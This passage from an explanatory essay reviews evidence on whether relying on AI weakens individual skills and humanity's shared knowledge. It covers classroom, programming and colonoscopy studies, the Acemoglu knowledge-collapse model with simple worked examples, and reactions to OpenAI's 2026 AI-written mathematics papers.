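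One of the largest experiments took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes. Some students had a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. A third group practised without AI. All of them then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

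| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | No difference |

These are relative differences. If students without AI had averaged 60 points on the test, those with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50.

Students who used the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as their classmates but knew no more at the end. Success with an aid is therefore a poor measure of learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they could learn, so they may not have realised this.

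The experiment covered one school, one subject and a model from 2023. It compared students with their classmates rather than with their own earlier scores, so it shows that some students learned less than they could have, not that they lost knowledge they already had.

Adults can miss out on learning at work in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship in which Shen did the work, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This is a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations,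 so the average programmer without AI did better than roughly three quarters of those who had it.

The programmers with AI finished only a couple of minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although all of them completed the second task and four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The quiz gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill that people who supervise AI-written code especially need. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find errors.

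Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
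| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The differences are striking, but a group of two people is very small, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the programmers were told to work as fast as possible, which is a poor way to learn.

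In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a group that worked unaided.

### Skills that experts lose

Colonoscopy has been used to test whether working with AI weakens an established skill. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. The study compared examinations from the three months before the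 system was introduced with examinations from the three months after in which it was switched off.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years. Before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the cause was deskilling, a few months of using AI weakened a skill that these doctors had practised for decades.

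There are good reasons to doubt that deskilling was the whole cause. On 1 January 2022, during the second period, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking.

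The results from examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. It seems at least as likely that a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without AI. Detection also fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

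By contrast, a longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study followed doctors at a single centre for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved when they worked without the AI, perhaps because they had learned from its markings where to look. Those who had started with a lower rate neither improved nor declined. This study wasn't randomised either, and developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

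Three years of data are better evidence of lasting effects than three months, and a decline that appears at four centres but not at a fifth could depend on how each centre uses the system. Neither study included beginners, who would have to learn to spot adenomas while the AI marks them.

### Willingness to try

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 1,222 paid online participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get the answer by typing a single word. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. The second trial repeated the first with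 a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

| Trial | Recruited | Analysed | Solved alone (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 667 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

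The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this screen by copying the AI's answers. The screen and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

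In the second trial, everyone took a short test before getting any help, and Liu and colleagues used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. This trial is the largest and most careful of the three, so the case that AI lowers persistence rests mainly on the reading trial, which had only 168 people.

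Liu and colleagues suggest that AI affected some people in the second trial more than the average shows. About 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. People in the AI group who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither had help from AI, so that 12-point gap must come from differences between the people, and it is as large as the gap between the answer-seekers and the group without AI.

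Some of the fall in problems solved is probably due to missed practice, since people who copy 12 answers practice less than people who work them out. Annoyance may explain some of the skipping. With nothing at stake, a person who has just lost a convenient tool might skip three fraction problems and still work hard the next morning. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

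### Attention, memory and reasoning

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and the brain, measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person completed three sessions under the same condition. In a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions.

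The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had written minutes earlier. When former ChatGPT users wrote without the tool in the fourth session, some of their connectivity remained low. Many people took this as a sign that the damage continues after people stop using the tool.

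The study by Kosmyna and colleagues is too weak to support that conclusion. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, estimate that a design of this kind needs about 159 people. Kosmyna and colleagues also made a very large number of statistical comparisons without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. The preprint's results and discussion sections give opposite accounts of which group did better at quoting in the fourth session. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more offloading always means more cognitive debt.

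Even if the measurements are sound, weak connectivity need not mean weak thinking. Stanković and colleagues suggest shifts of attention, changes of strategy or lower motivation as other explanations. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves interpret a drop in the ChatGPT group's connectivity between sessions as the brain becoming more efficient in a familiar setting. They also report that teachers and an AI judge gave high marks to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone. People who can't quote an essay that a chatbot largely wrote are mostly failing to recall the chatbot's sentences, not their own thoughts. Kosmyna has rejected headlines about stupidity and "brain rot", and stressed that her team found a change in brain activity during one task, not permanent damage.

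Psychologists who reviewed the wider evidence in 2026 concluded that core capacities are "stubbornly resistant" to change. Research on brain training fits this conclusion, since people who practise working-memory exercises usually become much better at those exercises but hardly better at anything else. If months of deliberate practice barely raise a basic capacity, a few months of using a chatbot probably wouldn't lower it much.

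That argument is strongest for adults. Longer schooling seems to raise scores on intelligence tests, so mental work in childhood may build capacities as well as skills. Chatbots are too new for any of these experiments to have followed children who had one from the age of six.

### When AI help teaches

Students can learn from an aid that withholds the answer. Kestin, Miller and colleagues reported in 2025 that students in a Harvard physics course learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time. The trial covered only two lessons, but it tested students without the tutor, so their scores weren't inflated by AI help as the Turkish students' practice results were.

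Experts can also learn from machines that outperform them. Transformer describes a study, led by the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, of professional players of the board game Go. After the AI system AlphaGo beat a human champion, the professionals began to play better moves that nobody had seen before. One former champion said the machine made him realise he needed to study more. However, Go professionals have an unusual reason to learn, because they compete without AI.

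Most users have no such reason. A well-designed tutor helps only the people who use it, and a chatbot that gives the answer is usually one click away. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, more than twice as many people took the answers as asked for hints. They expect measures aimed at users to have only marginal effects, so they conclude that developers should train AI systems to give weight to what users can do later without help. A company that did this alone might lose customers to a rival whose chatbot just answered the question.

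### The person with the tool

A more basic objection to nearly all these experiments is that they take the tool away before measuring people's ability. In 1998 Chalmers and fellow philosopher Andy Clark argued in *The Extended Mind* that a mind can include things outside the skull. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook serves as Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it contains.

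On this view, tests should measure the person together with a reliable tool. Testing someone without their chatbot is like testing Otto's memory without his notebook, which would show only that he depends on it. Clark has since written that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done". Someone who always reaches her destination with a phone has lost nothing that matters to her, even if she could not have found it alone.

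This is a good answer to anyone who mourns a skill for its own sake, and most of us accept it for long division. By Clark and Chalmers's own conditions, it works less well for chatbots. Otto wrote his notebook himself, and it doesn't change unless he changes it. A company can alter a chatbot overnight, raise its price or withdraw it, and chatbots sometimes give false answers in a confident tone. A user who trusts the chatbot as readily as Otto trusts his notebook will accept those errors, but checking every answer requires the skill the chatbot was supposed to replace. Transformer adds that a chatbot comes across as an oracle to consult, so people may not experience it as part of their own thinking.

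Some skills also have to be learned before others. Liu and colleagues accept that people can leave fractions to a machine, but a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. A child who relies on the machine may do well at fractions and still be unable to go on to anything the machine can't do.

Researchers could test the extended-mind view by comparing how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform, which most of the experiments above did not do. If the pair does better than the AI alone, the person is contributing something, and it makes sense to speak of an extended mind. If it doesn't, the person adds nothing to the result, and it would be odd to say that human intelligence is thriving, even though the total amount of intelligent work might be higher than ever.

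### From a short experiment to a whole civilisation

Liu and colleagues offer their trials as evidence for gradual disempowerment in individuals. Three further things would have to be true for results from fifteen minutes of work on fractions to imply a threat to humanity's thinking.

Short studies of AI use are evidence of long-term harm only if their results hold over decades of use. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the best evidence of a lasting effect, a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. This suggests that the harm doesn't disappear immediately. But the analysis wasn't a randomised trial, and much else changed in education during those years.

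A simple model shows why the long run is hard to predict. Let *S* be the share of a full skill that someone has. Each month she forgets a share *f* of what she has, and practice restores a share *p* of what is missing. Her skill settles where the two balance:

*p*(1 − *S*) = *fS*, so *S* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*).

Now add the last step of the mechanism, in which a less skilled person relies on the aid more and so practises less. If practice is proportional to skill, so that *p* = *kS*, the balance moves to *S* = 1 − *f*/*k*, and skill runs down to nothing if *k* is no larger than *f*. With invented numbers (2% forgotten each month, and practice that initially holds skill at 90%), the results are:

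| Practice rate, compared with before | Final skill if practice doesn't depend on skill | Final skill if practice falls along with skill |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 82% | 80% |
| A fifth | 64% | 50% |
| A tenth | 47% | 0% |

In both versions, people can offload half of their practice and lose little skill. The versions differ greatly only when people offload nearly everything. Someone who observed users at the start of the table could not tell which version was true, and an experiment lasting fifteen minutes or even three months has much the same limitation. Whether skill levels off or disappears depends on how strongly reliance leads to more reliance, which is the least tested step in the mechanism.

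The loss would also have to affect either basic capacities or skills that society can't do without. The evidence on basic capacities is weak, as Kosmyna's study illustrates. Critical skills are a more realistic worry, and studying them means studying experts rather than the average person. A country can build safe bridges when most adults can't add fractions, but not when none of its engineers can check an AI's design, however good its schools are. The most worrying results may therefore be the programmers' low debugging scores and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that employment of beginners is falling in jobs exposed to AI. If firms hire fewer beginners, and those beginners learn less from the work, there will eventually be fewer experts.

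Finally, the loss would have to continue after people noticed it. Schools can hold supervised exams, and hospitals can schedule days without AI. People who know they are losing a skill can practise it, unless they already depend on AI too heavily to stop using it.

Findings are mixed on whether people notice when they learn less with AI. The Turkish students overrated their learning, whereas the programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't. Even people who notice may not stop, because a student who gives up the chatbot on her own will hand in worse homework than her classmates, and an employee who does so will probably work more slowly. Each has a reason to keep using AI even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

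A decline in an ability is easier to detect when the ability is already measured. Hospitals already count how often doctors find adenomas, so Budzyń and colleagues could detect a change within three months and argue about its cause. Hardly anyone keeps similar records of how well people judge, argue or plan research, so those abilities could decline for years before anyone had data to show it.

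## Loss of shared human knowledge

An engineer who forgets how to check a bridge design can relearn it from textbooks or other engineers. A society loses this knowledge only if too few people keep it up to date and pass it on. *Knowledge collapse* is the extreme case, in which people stop renewing their shared general knowledge and it declines.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could cause a loss of shared human knowledge even while it gives everyone good advice. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

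### How good advice could use up knowledge

The model includes two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, such as an understanding of how a disease works. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one person's situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat the patient if she doesn't understand the disease.

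A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. Her reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient well, while the general lesson mostly benefits other doctors. If an AI system diagnoses the patient for her, she has less reason to work through the case and adds less to medical knowledge. Meanwhile, existing knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. As general knowledge declines, studying a case becomes less useful, so doctors put even less effort into it.

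In the equations, each person estimates both the general state of the world and her own situation, and does best if both estimates are close enough to the truth. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of her knowledge of her own situation. Higher precision means smaller errors. Let *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*) be the chances that the estimates are close enough. If she makes effort *e*, her expected payoff is

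*aP*(*X*) + *bP*(*X*)*P*(*Y*) − *e*^α ÷ α.

The last term is the cost of effort, and α is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. *P*(*Y*) appears only multiplied by *P*(*X*), so knowing her own situation is worth nothing without general knowledge. Her knowledge of that situation is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *ce* + *A*,

where *Y*₀ is what she knew already, *ce* is what she learns through effort, and *A* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Extra precision helps less when she already has a lot, so a larger *A* makes effort less worthwhile.

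General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1 ÷ *X*(next) = 1 ÷ (*X* + *kE*) + *d*,

where *E* is the total effort of everyone in a community that shares knowledge, *k* is how much that effort adds, and *d* is the uncertainty that builds up as the world changes. One person's effort hardly affects *E*, so nobody has a selfish reason to take it into account. *A* does not appear in this equation at all. In the basic model, AI affects general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

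### The threshold

The outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when it becomes less rewarding. In the model, this elasticity is ε = 1 ÷ (α − 1), and its critical value is 4. Above that value, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%.

The threshold of 4 comes from the case where general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero. Change in the world then destroys about *dX*² of it each period, so maintaining it takes effort proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, so people make an effort proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, this effort shrinks faster than *X*² as *X* falls, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

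If ε is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If ε is above 4, the outcome depends on whether AI accuracy exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a large stock of it, but one that starts below a tipping point eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above the threshold, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level. Because the long-run level drops suddenly at the threshold, a community could see only moderate losses until shortly before collapse became unavoidable.

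Welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate, or in some cases falls from the start. Once advice is already good, improving it helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it is left. Welfare is therefore highest at a level of accuracy below the collapse threshold. For very large communities, this level approaches 1/α of the threshold. When ε is above 4, α is between 1 and 1.25, so the best level is at least 80% of the threshold. A regulator who aimed for it would be at most 20% below a threshold that nobody has located.

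Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media turned these results into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. The model guarantees collapse only if effort is elastic enough and AI is accurate enough. But even when the elasticity, ε, is below 4, welfare in the model approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

A much simpler model, which does not come from the paper, shows a threshold with easy numbers. Let *G* be the amount of shared knowledge and *q* the accuracy of AI, from 0 to 1. Each period, *G* loses 20% and gains *e*, where *e* is the smaller of 1 and 0.5(1 − *q*)*G*. People can thus make an effort of at most 1, and they make less if AI is accurate or knowledge is scarce. While effort is below its maximum, *G* is multiplied each period by

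0.8 + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1.3 − 0.5*q*,

which is less than 1 when *q* is greater than 0.6. Starting from *G* = 5, the results are:

| AI accuracy *q* | Effort in the first period | Change in *G* per period | *G* after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | None | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | −5% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −10% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −20% | 0.5 |

Suppose AI advice is worth *qG* to the people who use it. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 immediately increases the advice's value from 2.5 to 4, but the value then falls by 10% a period and is below 2.5 by the sixth period. The better AI would look like an improvement to anyone who judged it on the first five periods. The simple model has no tipping point, however, so *G* would recover from any level above zero if *q* fell below 0.6 again. This is not always true in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

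### Less accurate AI, or better sharing

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy for cases where effort is highly elastic. First, a regulator withholds AI advice completely, so people must learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. Then the regulator allows advice again, but adds enough random error to keep its accuracy at the optimal level. The policy works only if general knowledge has not already fallen below the tipping point that would apply without AI.

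The case for the first phase depends on measuring welfare as an average over an endless future, which a moratorium of any finite length does not reduce. A patient who died during the moratorium because her doctor lacked good advice would not affect that average. If people living now counted for more than a negligible share of the total, a long moratorium would be much harder to justify.

Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a general limit would need international agreement on how to measure accuracy. They think limits in single professions are more realistic, because some professions already regulate how their members give advice.

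The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for example through public forums, open repositories and professional networks. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. In very large communities, though, the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so each doubling raises it by the same amount. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes both remedies. Better pooling seems the safer choice, since it would be worth having even if the model were wrong.

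### Would people really stop learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the threshold depends. A value above 4 is high, since most estimates of how strongly working hours respond to pay are well below that, although effort to learn might respond differently. The critical value also changes if contributions to general knowledge come mainly from hard cases. For instance, if doubling a person's effort quadruples her contribution, an elasticity above 2 is enough.

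The elasticity of effort surely differs between fields. Kallel and El Louadi point out that doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to think about, and don't abandon their training because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training can make effort less elastic. Collapse is therefore more plausible in fields where people learn only to get a task done and nobody checks what they know.

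Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is alike. Generations don't overlap, nobody enjoys learning more than anyone else, and general knowledge is only a by-product. Real societies have older experts whose main work is preserving and teaching what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose role evolutionary anthropologists use to help explain why people live so long after having children. AI advice doesn't take away these experts' reason to teach.

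Robbins is mathematically right that general knowledge can't fall to zero if some people keep contributing when everyone else stops, but it can still fall a long way. In the simple model with *q* = 0.8, if devoted experts add a constant 0.2 each period, *G* settles at 2, which is 60% below where it started. The experts of 2060 will come from today's beginners, so this protection could weaken within a generation if fewer beginners become experts.

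Kallel and El Louadi also recall earlier false alarms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about printing and the internet. This is a reason to be sceptical initially, but they acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, because writing stored the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks some knowledge in Britain's skilled trades has already collapsed without AI. He says employers had less reason to train people who could easily take their skills elsewhere. He offers no data, but the example shows that the general problem of people paying for learning without getting most of the benefit is older than AI.

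### Public questions and private answers

The best evidence that AI reduces contributions to public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar platforms whose users had less access to it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

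Not all of this is a loss. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research showing that the decline on Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users and that the remaining questions are more complex and better documented. If beginners take routine questions to a chatbot, experts have more time for the hard ones, but some of those beginners would otherwise have stayed and become experts who answer questions.

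The reasoning may also have moved instead of disappearing. Programmers still solve problems in private chats and on company sites, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that a count of public posts can't distinguish this from a real decline. Even a move would matter for shared knowledge, because a programmer's colleagues can't read a private conversation, though an AI company may be able to train its next model on it.

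The theory also predicts that AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing. In programming, AI has so far improved as Stack Overflow declined, going from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take hours. This doesn't refute the theory, because the effect could take longer to appear. Programs are also unusually easy to test, so AI can generate its own examples and learn from the ones that work. Medicine and management would be better tests because feedback there is slow and ambiguous.

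### AI that adds to general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most vulnerable to contrary evidence, and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist.

In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds a constant amount of new general knowledge each period. Knowledge then can't reach zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. That result depends on AI's contribution staying constant as its advice improves. If AI that gives better advice also makes more discoveries, which seems likely, general knowledge can grow. In the simple model with *q* = 0.8, AI would have to add 0.5 each period, half of what people used to add on their own, to keep *G* at 5.

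Mathematics is the clearest test so far. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal".

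A year earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of problems had missed. The mistake embarrassed OpenAI, but finding forgotten work can also renew shared knowledge.

The 2026 manuscripts vary widely in quality. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the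 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

People may learn little even from a correct proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

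A Lean proof doesn't resolve this difficulty. It shows that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does, and they need an explanation they can follow. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about fluid flow equations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. If so, the computer checked a different argument from the one mathematicians can read.

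### Knowledge that nobody understands

Whether such a proof counts as human knowledge depends partly on what people want from it. People already rely on many things they don't understand. Most people who take antibiotics couldn't explain how they work, but some biologists could. A proof that no person can follow is different, because people could only use another machine to check or explain it.

A proof can be useful even to people who haven't followed it. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, computer scientists can stop relying on the assumption without following the argument. But to extend the argument, or to tell whether it applies to a slightly different problem, they need to know why it works.

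If human intelligence includes the knowledge that people hold and renew together, a machine-checked proof that nobody understands counts only in part, because people hold the result but can't renew it. Such proofs might keep AI advice accurate, and so prevent the fall in welfare that Acemoglu and colleagues fear, while human understanding continued to decline. AI-produced knowledge could therefore prevent most of the practical harm of knowledge collapse without preserving human knowledge.

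People may come to understand AI-produced results later. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May and that the disproof has already inspired further work. This is OpenAI's own assessment, but people have learned from machines before, as Go players did from AlphaGo. The mathematician Terence Tao imagines large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on understanding its results.

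Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that checking the manuscripts could take years. If AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, people will understand a shrinking share of known mathematics. That alone would not be a loss of knowledge, because people could still understand more mathematics than ever before.

An actual loss would require mathematicians to learn or share less, and there are early reports of this. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told Business Insider that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. He also suggested that some now fear that they helped OpenAI by using its tools, and may talk less openly about their work. Buckmaster is not neutral, because he has accused OpenAI of using his ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI denies.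 But the model predicts the behaviour he describes, because the reward for solving a problem falls if a machine may solve it first, and ideas shared in public may help the machine do so.

### Narrower knowledge

Shared knowledge can also become less varied while people keep learning. The researcher Peterson called this "knowledge collapse", a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which quotes the definition, argues that similar answers from AI are not a problem in themselves but become one when a few AI systems are the main way people find things out, because views that rarely appear in those systems' answers are then hard to come across, even if they are still widely available in libraries.

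In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote with ChatGPT produced essays that were more alike than other participants' essays. This suggests some convergence, but the experiment covered only one writing task and is weak evidence about what a whole society knows.

Convergence could reinforce itself when chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this with search results that contain the AI's own earlier answers, and reports a collapse. The same could happen when people write the articles. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes her own article about them, she publishes the chatbot's list in text that AI detectors would not flag. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results created a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

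Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse the feedback mathematically. Everyone starts with one independent piece of evidence about some fact, and then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people she listens to. Ideally, everyone would end up with the plain average of all the original evidence. An AI system is added to the conversation, and its output changes according to

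*a*(next) = *ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*,

where *m* is a weighted average of people's current opinions and *ρ* is between 0 and 1. A low *ρ* means that the AI updates quickly. Each person then mixes the AI's output into her own opinion, so the AI trains on opinions it has already influenced.

Suppose there are two groups, one twice as large as the other, and people listen mostly to their own group. The larger group's evidence should get 67% of the weight. In the model's formulas, conversation without AI gives that evidence more than 67%, approaching 80% as the groups become more separate. If more than 80% of the AI's training weight is on the larger group, the AI always makes the final opinion less accurate. When the AI has only a modest influence, giving extra weight to the smaller group helps at intermediate levels of separation but does harm when the groups are well mixed or almost completely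 separate.

The main result is that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no choice of training weights improves on ordinary conversation under all the conditions considered, but some choices do if it updates slowly enough. A fast AI copies current opinions along with their distortions, while a slow one retains more of what people thought earlier, when their opinions were closer to the original evidence.

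This means only that no set of weights is guaranteed to help for every degree of separation and reliance in a wide range. A fast AI could still help in many of those cases. In the model, people also get no new evidence after the start. In reality they keep observing the world, and their observations could correct a shared mistake, as long as they don't trust the AI more than what they see.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one AI for everyone with several specialised ones, each trained on the opinions of the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic. The specialised systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single system worsens learning on at least one. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the specialised systems use only informed people's opinions, while the single system has to give each group's opinions the same weight on every topic.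 A general chatbot that learned whose opinions were reliable on each subject might avoid much of the loss.

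## When a loss of human ability becomes permanent

If a society loses half its ability to do something important and relearns it sixty years later, it has lost the equivalent of thirty years of that ability. If it never relearns it, it loses half of everything its people would ever have done with that ability. Permanence separates a serious harm from an existential catastrophe, which requires extinction or a lasting and drastic loss of potential.

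Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a rough equation for this:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope.

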